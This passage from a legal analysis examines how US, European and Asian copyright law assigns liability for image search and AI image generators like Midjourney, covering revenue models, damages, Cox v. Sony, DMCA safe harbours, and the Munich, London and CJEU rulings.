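| Flat fee of $10 per user | $500,000 from the users who made them | Some users joined, stayed or paid more because of its characters |
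| Credits at 10 cents per image | $100,000 | Users paid for the infringing images |

The studio has the strongest claim against the version that sells credits, even though the flat fee produces a larger figure. A credit spent on a Vader picture is payment for that picture, much like the department store's percentage on a bootleg record. The operator could reply that the user would otherwise have spent the credit on a picture of a heron, but the department store was liable even though its customers might have bought legitimate records instead. The operator would have a better argument if it sold credits in large bundles in advance, because that is closer to a flat fee.

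Under the flat fee, the $500,000 is almost no evidence that the studio's characters attracted subscribers, because the 50,000 users might have paid anyway. If the studio can show that 2,000 of them would have cancelled had the service blocked its characters, those users account for $20,000 a month, or 0.2% of revenue. That should be enough in the Ninth Circuit, where the draw needn't be substantial.

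The advertising version is the least certain. Each infringing image earns the operator another 10 cents, which looks like a direct benefit, but the advertiser pays for the user's attention and would have paid the same for the heron. After the ruling for Meta, a careful studio would want evidence that its characters brought people to the service or made them use it more. Switching from subscriptions to advertising therefore wouldn't clearly reduce an operator's risk of vicarious liability, and charging by the image would probably increase it.

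### What an owner can recover

A copyright owner who wins may choose to recover either their actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the infringement, or statutory damages, which the court or jury sets within limits in the Copyright Act. The owner has the same choice when Midjourney is the direct infringer, so how Midjourney charges can affect what it owes even if it doesn't affect whether it infringed.

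Under 17 U.S.C. § 504(b), a copyright owner seeking the infringer's profits has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from sources other than the copyrighted work. But courts do not let an owner simply present a company's total revenue. If the infringement is only indirectly linked to the revenue, the owner must first show a causal connection between them.

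It can be hard to show that an infringing image brought in revenue. The Seattle Symphony used an image of a public artwork by Jack Mackie, without his permission, in a brochure it mailed for a concert series. In *Mackie v. Rieser* (2002), the Ninth Circuit refused him a share of the subscription revenue because only speculation connected the image to anyone's decision to subscribe. The heron photographer would face the same difficulty if she claimed a share of Midjourney's $200 million.

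In the invented example, the studio could start with $100,000 a month from the service that sells credits, since users paid for the infringing images directly. If each image cost four cents to produce, the operator could subtract $40,000, and it would argue that its technology earned much of the remaining $60,000. The studio would probably have to start with a smaller figure against the flat-fee service, the $20,000 paid by users it could show would have left. Revenue from advertising shown beside the infringing images is easier to connect to them than subscription revenue, but the operator would argue that the advertisers were paying for its audience.

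Statutory damages don't require any of this. The Congressional Research Service gives the range as $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. If the characters came from ten films, and each film counted as one work, the studio could recover between $7,500 and $300,000, or as much as $1.5 million if the infringement was wilful. The range would be the same whether the service made its money from advertising, a flat fee or credits. It also wouldn't normally grow with the number of images, so a service that made a million copies from ten films would face the same limits as one that made a hundred. An award of profits could therefore be worth more to the studio if the infringement continued for years.

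Revenue can still influence the amount within the range. The jury in the Cox case awarded $99,830.29 for each of 10,017 works, a total of $1 billion. The judge had told jurors that they could consider the profits Cox earned because of the infringement, among other things. When the Fourth Circuit held that Cox had not profited directly, it also cancelled the award, because the mistaken finding might have increased it. (The Supreme Court later removed the remaining basis for liability.)

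Small owners often can't claim statutory damages because the work generally must have been registered with the Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication. Studios routinely register their films, but a photographer who posted her heron picture online probably didn't register it. She would then have to prove her own losses, such as an unpaid licence fee, or connect some of the provider's revenue to her picture. She also generally couldn't recover her lawyers' fees, which the court may otherwise award to the winner.

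A copyright owner who loses may also have to pay the provider's legal fees. After Perfect 10 lost to Giganews, the trial judge ordered Perfect 10 to pay more than $5.6 million in fees and costs, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order.

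## Liability for assisting infringement, and the takedown rules

A provider can also be liable, whether or not it profits, for helping other people infringe, which is called contributory infringement. The doctrine used to give copyright owners a fairly good way to hold a search engine responsible for the infringing pages it led people to. The studios suing Midjourney have also pleaded it, in case the court decides that subscribers make the infringing pictures. In March 2026, the Supreme Court made such claims much harder to win.

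### The old rule for search engines

In *Perfect 10*, Judge Ikuta held that Google could be contributorily liable for other websites' copying if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available through its system, could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and kept providing access. If the photographer told Google that a particular page had copied her heron picture, and Google could easily drop the page from its results but did not, it could be liable for that page's infringement. She would not need to show that Google wanted anyone to copy her work.

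Ikuta sent the question of whether Google had broken this rule back to Judge Matz, because the two sides disagreed about whether Perfect 10's notices were adequate and whether Google had a workable way to block the pictures.

Under the same rule, the studios would have had a decent claim against Midjourney. Midjourney admits that the studios sent it demands before suing and that it already limits violent and nude images, so limiting images of Darth Vader could count as a simple measure. Midjourney's best answer would have been that it had no notice of specific infringing material. It argues that it cannot know whether a particular image infringes unless the owner identifies the image and explains how someone is using it.

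### Cox v. Sony

The Fourth Circuit overturned the verdict that the internet provider Cox was vicariously liable for its customers' infringement, but upheld the verdict of contributory infringement because Cox kept serving customers it knew were likely to infringe again. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the contributory infringement ruling.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts (inducement) or sold a service with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use (a service tailored to infringement).

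Both tests come from Supreme Court cases about copying technology. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), Universal and Disney, which are now suing Midjourney, sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder. They lost because people could use the recorder lawfully, such as to record a programme and watch it later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies had set out to attract people who wanted to infringe to their file-sharing software. The Court held that a company that does this is liable, even if its software also has lawful uses.

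Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that Congress usually imposes such liability expressly when it wants to. He therefore would not extend liability beyond what the Court had already recognised in *Sony* and *Grokster*. He added that merely knowing that some customers will infringe, or failing to stop them, does not prove intent. Cox had sent warnings, suspended accounts and closed some, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

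The music companies argued that Congress must have expected internet providers to be liable in cases like this, since it had created safe harbours to protect them. Thomas replied that the safe harbours only provide defences, so a provider that doesn't qualify for one is not necessarily liable.

Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a recorder and had no further contact with the buyer, while a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and may learn that a particular one is infringing. The objection is stronger for image generators than for internet access, because the operator's computers process every request and the resulting picture.

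Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. She would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability, which applies when a company helps someone do wrong and intends the person to succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent when a company acts knowing that infringement is substantially certain to follow.

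Cox would not have been liable even under Sotomayor's test, because it didn't know who was infringing. A notice identified only an internet connection, which might serve a whole family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password or a university hall. Midjourney knows much more, since each prompt comes from a particular account. But it usually doesn't know what happens to the picture, so it might not know whether a subscriber wants Darth Vader for a satirical post or for T-shirts. Sotomayor's test would have allowed a claim about subscribers whose plans were obvious, but the majority's test also requires inducement or tailoring.

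### How much of the old rule survives

Read literally, *Cox* abolishes the simple measures rule. In April the Supreme Court also set aside a Fifth Circuit ruling against another internet provider, Grande, and told the court to reconsider it. Ochoa lists that ruling among those that had applied the same rule. If lower courts follow *Cox* closely, a search engine that ignored the photographer's notice would not be contributorily liable for the page that copied her heron photo.

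Some judges may still apply the simple measures rule after *Cox*. *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling made six days after *Cox* in the same federal district as the Midjourney case. Photographer Michael Grecco's company said it had sent Twitter takedown notices about 111 infringing items and that Twitter had done nothing. The judge let the claims proceed under the simple measures rule. In a footnote, she distinguished *Cox* on the ground that Twitter had known about the infringement and taken no action.

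Goldman points out that the music companies had sent Cox many notices too, and suspects that the judge had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, takes the judge's ruling more seriously and reads it as a warning to companies that ignore concrete notices. The firm has some basis for distinguishing such companies from Cox, which had at least discouraged infringement. But although discouraging infringement is evidence against inducement, doing nothing is not the same as encouraging it. The Twitter judge herself found that failing to remove pictures did not show any aim of promoting infringement.

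Owners also have to frame their claims carefully. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) reports that the judge in the suit over Eminem's songs dismissed a separate claim for inducement, reasoning that after *Cox*, inducement is only a way of proving contributory infringement.

### The first AI cases after Cox

Most contributory infringement claims against AI companies relied on the knowledge and material contribution test, which the Supreme Court rejected, and several copyright owners have dropped them. The New York Times dropped its claim against OpenAI in June 2026, after OpenAI asked the judge to rule on it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* also reports that music publishers had already dropped their secondary claims against Anthropic.

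The judge had dismissed the publishers' claims even before *Cox*, with permission to try again. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for copyrighted lyrics. The studios should find it easier to point to actual users, since Midjourney's records contain tens of millions of prompts associated with their works.

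The Times also tried to replace its old claim with a new one against Microsoft, alleging that it had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it for training on copyrighted work. The new claim was meant to fit the "tailored" test, with OpenAI rather than ChatGPT's users as the direct infringer. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* reports that Judge Stein refused to allow it because the newspapers had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. He permanently dismissed their old claims. He did not reject the new theory, and copyright owners may try it against companies that supply computing power to image generators.

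A similar theory has already survived one motion in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, where authors sued the chip company over a toolkit for building language models. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit had many lawful uses, as Cox's internet service did. But the authors objected to particular scripts in it, which they said only downloaded and prepared The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. On 5 May 2026 the judge held that the scripts plausibly had no lawful use, so the claim could continue. The authors still have to prove what the scripts were for.

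The NVIDIA ruling shows that much depends on what a judge treats as the service. Midjourney as a whole clearly has lawful uses. The company says that subscribers have made more than a billion images and that the vast majority have nothing to do with the studios' works. Even a much lower share would leave many unrelated images. The studios would have a stronger case if they could isolate a feature with no purpose other than infringement. A downloadable add-on that only made a model draw Spider-Man accurately would be a good candidate, though its maker could answer that people use it for parody.

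The artists' case against Stability AI is another comparison, but Judge Orrick ruled before *Cox*. In August 2024 he let the artists pursue an inducement claim over Stable Diffusion. He found it plausible that Stability had designed the model to facilitate infringement, based on the artists' allegations about how it was built and the chief executive's remark that it could recreate its training images.

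That reasoning looks weaker now. Designing a product that can be used to infringe is closer to the "tailored" test than to inducement, and Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses. The chief executive was boasting about what the model could do, and an invitation to copy would be better evidence of inducement. The claim still matters for outputs that people make by running the model on their own computers.

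### What could show that Midjourney encouraged infringement

Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt in July 2026 to reject the studios' contributory claim without a trial. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) summarises its argument that nothing shows it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. The studios answered in August that their complaints contain many allegations of intent and that the motion failed to address vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney replied that the studios offer only unsupported conclusions and the conduct of third parties, and that the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). PayAuthors had reported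 no ruling by 17 October.

The Supreme Court's older cases give some idea of what would be enough for liability. In 1911 the Court held the film company Kalem liable for cinemas' unauthorised performances of *Ben-Hur*. Kalem had sold the films to dealers and advertised them as a way to dramatise the story. In *Grokster*, the Court relied on three facts together: the companies had aimed their software at former Napster users, had not tried to develop filters, and earned more from advertising as more people used the software.

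**Advertising.** A Midjourney advertisement that showed Batman and invited people to make their own would be strong evidence that the company encouraged infringement. Disney and Universal alleged that Midjourney promoted itself with their characters. According to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*, they alleged that it used outputs publicly to attract new customers and persuade existing ones to upgrade. Midjourney replied that the complaint contained no examples of this marketing. If that is right, the studios may need to add some or find them in Midjourney's records.

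**Galleries.** If Midjourney's staff chose pictures of Darth Vader for prominent places on Explore, the gallery would work much like an advertisement. A page that software fills with whatever subscribers have made would be weaker evidence, and Midjourney would call those pictures third-party conduct. Records of how Midjourney ranks and selects pictures would therefore be useful to both sides. A help page that used "Darth Vader" as a sample prompt would probably be better evidence than either kind of gallery, because Midjourney itself would have suggested the request.

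**Filters.** In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document for the court, the studios said that after they sued, Midjourney added protections to its video service that blocked it from animating some pictures of their characters. They said Midjourney removed these protections about two months later and had never tried to stop infringing still images.

Under *Grokster* and *Cox*, failing to filter isn't enough by itself to make a company liable for its users' infringement. Removing a working filter is deliberate, so it is somewhat better evidence of intent, but how much it proves depends on why the company removed it. An email about subscribers cancelling because they couldn't animate Batman would help the studios considerably, while complaints that the filter was blocking lawful fan art would help Midjourney.

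The companies in *Grokster* gave their software away and sold advertising. The Court treated the advertising as a sign that they meant to promote infringement, although it would not have been enough alone. A generator that earned money from each page view would fit this pattern better than one charging a flat fee, since each extra picture of Vader would bring in money. Midjourney sells subscriptions, so it earns more only if a subscriber upgrades or buys extra time.

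Midjourney can also point to its terms, which forbid infringement, and its procedure for reporting infringing images. Cox's warnings counted in Cox's favour even though it rarely closed accounts. A jury might give less weight to unenforced terms, but under current law the studios have to show that Midjourney encouraged infringement, and weak enforcement is not enough to show that.

### Why Cox doesn't protect a direct infringer

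*Cox* concerned liability for infringement by customers. A direct infringer is liable for its own copying, whatever it intended. If Judge Kronstadt decides that Midjourney makes the pictures, it will not matter whether Midjourney encouraged subscribers to ask for them. *Cox* also does not help Midjourney defend the training copies, because no subscriber made them.

The same is true of Midjourney's argument that its service is capable of substantial lawful uses. In the report to the court, Midjourney listed this as a possible bar to the studios' claims generally. The rule on lawful uses protected Sony because viewers, not Sony, operated the recorders. If Sony had recorded films itself and sent people the tapes, the lawful uses of its recorders would have been no defence, though it could still have argued fair use for particular copies.

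The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users do, as long as the companies do not infringe themselves. Copyright owners and AI companies therefore have more reason to fight over whether the user or the company makes an output. If a court decides that the user does, the company now escapes contributory liability in most cases and faces only the vicarious claim. Before *Cox*, it would often have faced a claim based on the copyright owner's notices as well.

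Owners could also claim direct infringement, based on the Twitter ruling. The judge held that ignoring the notices could make Twitter a direct infringer, because it controlled whether the pictures stayed up. If Judge Kronstadt agreed, an operator that ignored a notice about a picture in its gallery could be directly liable for displaying it. Goldman doubts that this reasoning fits the Ninth Circuit's rules on volitional conduct, and notes that a Northern California judge rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June 2026.

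### The safe harbours

Section 512 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, contains four safe harbours for online providers, two of which could matter here. Section 512(d) covers search tools, such as indexes and links, that refer users to infringing material elsewhere. Section 512(c) covers material that a provider stores at a user's direction, such as a video on YouTube.

Under either safe harbour, the provider must not know about the particular infringement, or must act quickly to remove the material once it does. It must also promptly remove or disable access to material when an owner sends a proper notice. It cannot receive a financial benefit directly attributable to infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. It also needs a reasonable policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Cox could not use a safe harbour because it did not meet this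 requirement. The provider does not have to search for infringement.

Section 512(d) fits the links in image search well. When Google links to a page that has copied the heron photograph, any liability for the page's infringement comes from the link, which Google can remove after a notice. The section fits thumbnails less well because Google makes and stores those copies itself, so fair use is a more secure defense for them.

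An image generator's output doesn't fit section 512(d), because the generator doesn't send the user to a picture somewhere else. Midjourney could use the section for links to other websites if it ever displayed them, but that protection would not extend to the generated pictures beside them.

Section 512(c) is Midjourney's better argument. Midjourney could argue that it stores pictures at its subscribers' direction, as YouTube does for its users. It listed the safe harbours among the legal issues in the case, and it complains that the studios never used its takedown procedure, under which it asks owners for the web address of each infringing image.

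This seems right for a picture that a subscriber uploads. It is harder to apply to an output, because the protection covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". The Ninth Circuit read those words broadly in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners* (2013), holding that they covered a video website's automatic conversion of uploaded files into other formats. But the website's users had supplied those videos. If a Midjourney output copies Batman, the model makes the copy before anyone stores it, so a claim about generating the picture is not a claim about storage.

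Storing the picture afterwards and showing it on Explore are closer to what YouTube does. The studios would still answer that Midjourney supplied Batman in response to a few words from the subscriber. Midjourney's argument would weaken further if its staff selected the pictures for Explore. In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a website might lose the protection if moderators acting for it had approved the posts, since it might then have published them at its own direction.

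| Activity | Possible safe harbour | Main difficulty for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Google links to a full-size picture | Search tools, § 512(d) | Must remove the link after a proper notice |
| Google shows a thumbnail | Doubtful | Google makes and stores the copy |
| Midjourney stores a subscriber's upload | User storage, § 512(c) | Must remove the upload after a proper notice |
| Midjourney trains on a picture | None | Midjourney did the copying |
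| Midjourney generates an output | Probably none | The copying happens before storage |
| Midjourney shows an output on Explore | Perhaps § 512(c) | The model supplied the picture |

The bar on financial benefit could also exclude Midjourney from section 512's protection. It resembles the test for vicarious liability, but courts require more control under section 512 than the ability to delete material, because the statute itself requires providers to remove infringing material. In *Shelter Capital*, the Ninth Circuit said that substantial influence over users' activities could be enough. The operator of an image generator has considerable influence, since its model determines what Batman looks like and its filters block some prompts. The studios would still have to connect the infringement to revenue, as they would for vicarious liability.

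Sotomayor warned that *Cox* makes the safe harbours obsolete, because internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability for their customers' infringement. Ochoa thinks that companies that store material will still want the safe harbours, since they may face direct or vicarious claims that do not depend on intent. Midjourney is in that position, so it has reason to keep its takedown procedure even if it wins its motion.

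The takedown procedure would help the photographer less than it does against Google. If she found a close copy of her heron photograph on Explore, she could have it removed. But the model could produce another copy the next day, and she would have to find that one and send a new notice. If a subscriber generated a copy privately in Stealth Mode, she would have no web address to report.

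## How courts in Europe and Asia treat the same questions

Most copyright statutes outside the United States list the permitted uses of a work, so judges cannot excuse a new use as fair because they think it is valuable. When image search began, hardly any country's list included thumbnails. European judges allowed them anyway, based on what owners had agreed to and what a search company could be expected to know. Those arguments have worked much less well for generative AI.

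### Consent in place of fair use

In the German case *Vorschaubilder* ("thumbnails"), an artist sued Google because its image search showed thumbnails in 2005 of pictures of her paintings that she had posted on her own website. An appeals court in Jena rejected her claim as an abuse of her rights, because she had set up the site to attract search engines. In April 2010 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, also ruled for Google, but for a different reason.

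The judges rejected most of Google's defences. Google kept the thumbnails on its own computers, so it had made the paintings available to the public, which only the artist may do. The exception for quotation did not apply because Google was not discussing the paintings, and the artist had not granted a licence. But she had put the pictures on the open web without using the available technical means to keep search engines out. The judges reasoned that anyone who does that must expect the customary uses, including image search, so Google could treat her conduct as consent. If she changed her mind, she had to block the crawler, because an automatic system cannot take account of a general objection while the page remains open to it.

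The judges in *Kelly* considered what thumbnails were for and whether they replaced the photographs, while the German judges based their decision on what the owner had done with her website and what people normally do with pictures on websites. The German reasoning did not depend on Google's profits, so a search engine that charged its users could have relied on the same consent if paid image search was also customary.

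Consent can only come from the owner, so it is harder to establish when someone else has posted the picture. The Federal Court of Justice addressed this in a second ruling, in 2011. A photographer had allowed some websites to show his portrait of a television presenter, but Google's thumbnails came from other sites that had no permission. The court held that his consent covered those thumbnails too, because a crawler cannot distinguish licensed copies from unlicensed ones. This reasoning would not have covered a picture that the owner had never released on the open web, such as Perfect 10's photographs.

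Some legislatures have instead passed copyright exceptions that cover search. Japan passed one in 2009 and replaced it in 2018 with broader ones. A service that helps people find information may now show minor parts of works, and anyone may use a work for a purpose other than enjoying what it expresses. The second rule is close to the American distinction between looking at a photograph for pleasure and using it to find things. It covers most AI training, commercial or not, but Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has advised that it does not cover training meant to make a model reproduce the creative expression in its training material. India's statute allows incidental storage of works to provide links or access, unless the owner has expressly forbidden it.

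### Linking for profit

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, made profit an explicit test in *GS Media* (2016). GeenStijl, a Dutch news site, had linked to leaked *Playboy* photographs on an Australian file storage site. When the publisher complained, GeenStijl refused to remove the link, and it linked to new copies as the files disappeared.

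Two years earlier the CJEU had held that linking to a work does not need permission if the owner has made it freely available online. *GS Media* concerned works posted without the owner's consent. The court held that linking to such a work infringes if the person linking knew, or ought to have known, that it was posted illegally. Someone who links without seeking profit usually has no easy way to know this. Someone who links for profit can be expected to check, so courts presume that they knew unless they prove otherwise.

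The test is blunter than any in the American rulings. It separates people who link for profit from people who don't, however the profit arises. A Hamburg court held later in 2016 that the link itself need not earn money if the website as a whole exists to make money. Advertising and subscriptions would therefore both trigger the presumption.

Applied literally, the presumption would have made image search nearly impossible in Europe, because a commercial search engine links to billions of pictures and checks the rights to almost none. The Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem in September 2017. The claimant, like Perfect 10, sold photographs through a password-protected website, and customers had posted some of them elsewhere without permission. The defendant ran a web portal whose free image search used Google's search engine, much as Amazon's did in the American case. Searching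 for certain models' names produced thumbnails of the claimant's pictures.

The owner had never released these pictures on the open web, so the portal could not rely on consent. The judges held that the presumption does not apply to search engines or to links that give access to them. The presumption assumes that a commercial linker can reasonably check each link. A service that finds pictures automatically cannot be expected to do this, and the internet depends on such services to be usable. The portal would be liable only if it knew or should have known that the pictures had been posted unlawfully, for instance because the owner had told it.

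The German judges thus excused search engines because of their function, even though the engines make money. An image generator cannot use this exemption for its outputs, because the presumption concerns what a linker knows about someone else's copy, whereas a generator's operator sends the picture from its own computers. If the picture reproduces the heron photograph, the operator's ignorance does not prevent infringement. If Midjourney showed links to similar pictures beside its outputs, the exemption might protect those links, but not the outputs.

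### Munich: song lyrics inside a language model

The most important German ruling on generative AI so far came from the Munich regional court on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics largely intact in response to simple requests, without searching the web.

The court held that OpenAI's models themselves contained copies of the lyrics. The texts were too long and distinctive for their appearance to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. OpenAI argued that a model stores only statistical patterns learned from its training data as a whole. The judges answered that copyright covers copies in any form, including a text fixed in a model as numerical values, even if people need a computer to read it. Judge Orrick had allowed the American artists to argue something similar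 about Stable Diffusion, but he only had to decide whether the claim could go forward.

OpenAI then relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically. Commercial companies may use the exception unless the copyright owner has reserved the right. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling training data, but held that it does not cover a complete work that remains in the finished model, because keeping the work is not analysis and harms the owner's ability to earn from it.

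The court also considered consent, the argument that had succeeded for Google's thumbnails. It held that training a model is not a customary use that owners had to expect. This could change, since what is customary depends on what people do. Someone who posts a photo online in 2026 can hardly be surprised that AI companies collect it. But the consent argument would then grow stronger as more companies trained without asking, and judges may well resist it for that reason.

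OpenAI also argued that its users were responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts. The court held OpenAI responsible instead, because it had chosen the training data, designed and trained the models, and run them, and because the prompts had been too simple to determine the content. Copyright owners make the same argument in American disputes over volitional conduct. Under this reasoning, OpenAI's subscription fees were irrelevant, and the operator of an advertising-funded chatbot would have been liable too. The ruling was open to appeal when the court delivered it.

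Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model is a copy only of what it has memorised. Image models seem to produce near-copies of particular photographs only rarely, so the heron photographer would first have to show that a simple prompt reproduces her picture. The ruling could help the studios more, because a model that reliably draws Darth Vader has plainly retained his appearance. But an expert would still have to show that the model had retained protected expression from a particular work, and the court did not consider characters.

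In another German case, this one over a photograph, Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B training collection, for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check whether it matched its text description. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2025.

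The research exception expressly covers only organisations that do not pursue commercial purposes or that reinvest their profits in research. LAION gave its collection away, and the first court did not hold companies' commercial use of it against LAION. Midjourney could not meet this condition whether it earned its money from subscriptions or advertising, and would have to rely on the general data mining exception.

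### London: a model that stores no pictures

Getty Images' London lawsuit against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion is the closest European case to the American suits against image generators. The High Court's judgment of 4 November 2025 did not decide most of Getty's copyright claims, because Getty dropped them before the end of the trial.

Getty dropped its claim that Stability infringed by training on its photographs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty accepted there was no evidence of training or development in the United Kingdom, whose copyright law covers only acts done there. Getty also dropped its claim over outputs. Stability had by then blocked the prompts that Getty complained of, so an injunction would have added little. A claim based on Getty's rights in its database depended on the abandoned claims and could not continue without them.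 Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge, Joanna Smith, later insisted that her order make clear the court had not decided the withdrawn claims.

This left secondary infringement, which means something different in British law than in American law. In Britain, it covers people who import or deal in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) sets out Getty's argument that importing the model into Britain and distributing it there infringed because making it there would have infringed.

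Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded file may count as one, as Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce the photographs and never has. Training on pictures changes a model's weights, but on the evidence before her, those weights did not contain the pictures.

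The London and Munich rulings, which appeared within a week of each other, answered different questions, although they seem to conflict. In London, Getty argued that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if no copy was made, as Tobitt (2025) puts it. It did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised particular photographs. In Munich, GEMA had nine texts that were reproduced on request. A British claimant with near-copies like those described in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* could argue that it is not bound by the London finding, which concerned the evidence in one trial.

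In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". She refused Stability permission to appeal her limited findings that it had infringed Getty's trade marks, which Popple and Acton (2026) describe as historic. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* notes that Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly. Getty's appeal reached that court in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot revive the claims over training and outputs.

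Several kinds of secondary infringement in Britain require the defendant to act in the course of a business, which covers services funded by advertising as well as those funded by subscriptions. Whether users receive the model matters more. Stability let people download Stable Diffusion, so Getty could argue that an article had been imported into the country. A Midjourney subscriber in London receives only pictures, so a claim against Midjourney there would probably have to concern the pictures.

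### The first generative AI case at the EU's highest court

*Like Company v Google*, a case before the CJEU, concerns a service that is partly a search engine and partly a generator. Google's chatbot Gemini can fetch web pages while it answers and use them to write its reply, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Like Company, which publishes Hungarian news websites, says that Gemini reproduced its articles between June 2023 and May 2024 and that Google had also trained its models on them.

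Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. The Budapest regional court sent the CJEU four questions in April 2025. The CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes a dispute over chatbot text "partially identical" to a publisher's web page. By the hearing in March 2026, the company was also complaining about Google Search and its AI features, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. A judge at the hearing asked whether Google accepted that a chatbot might memorise text. The reporter Hong writes that Google's lawyer could not rule it out completely, but said nothing showed that it had happened to these articles.

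On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges how to answer. Advocates General are independent advisers whose opinions do not bind the CJEU, though it often follows them. The judges are now deliberating.

Advocate General Szpunar thought the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an online use of a press publication. He answered them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he says that training involves reproduction but is generally allowed under the data mining exception. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the exception requires lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. Copyright owners can also opt out.

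Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) had gone further and argued that training as such is not reproduction, in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, an article that Google funded. The two views have the same result for most companies. However, owners who have opted out could object to training under Szpunar's view but not under the other.

His test for outputs resembles the American question about substitution. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the official press release, gives two ways a chatbot can infringe. It may access an article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. Or its answer may reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, though anyone may repeat the facts.

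Like Company's own example probably fails this test, because Gemini's summary was largely invented and so copied little of the article. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, one of Like Company's websites had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Asked to summarise the article, Gemini described a special pool, gave its dimensions, and mentioned public criticism, none of which was in the article. A publisher may still reasonably object to such a summary for other reasons.

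Google also argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly allow chatbots to use them. Szpunar rejected this argument, although a very similar one won Google its thumbnail case in 2010. The two positions are compatible because a thumbnail sends people to the artist's site, so an artist who welcomes visitors has a reason to accept it. The publisher Like Company earns its money from advertising on its pages, and loses that income when readers get the story from Gemini. Anyone who lets a search engine list a page has not agreed to be replaced, and a photographer could make the same argument about an image generator.

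The CJEU's press release also says that the chatbot's provider, and not its user, is liable if infringing uses are inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider has failed to take credible and effective measures against them. This test would be much harder on Midjourney than American contributory liability now is. Under *Cox*, failing to filter does not by itself make a company liable for its customers' infringement. On Szpunar's approach, the studios could win by showing that Midjourney had no effective filter for their characters. "Business model" presumably refers to what the service does with the works, since Google would be in the same position whether Gemini carried advertisements or charged a fee.

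In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 premises about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and objects most to the assumption that publishers can bargain with AI companies. If they can't, the right to refuse may be worth little to a small publisher that needs Google's traffic. Photographers who depend on image search would have the same problem.

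Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, thought Like Company's complaint plausible but urged caution, partly because the Hungarian court had conflated a chatbot, a language model and a search engine. That limits what the case can decide for image generators. Midjourney does not ordinarily fetch a particular page to produce an image, so the most relevant part of the opinion is the one on training, which Szpunar considered unnecessary.

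### China: paid pictures of Ultraman

Chinese courts have ruled against companies that sold image generation. In the two best-known cases, the same Shanghai company sued over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero it held a licence to.

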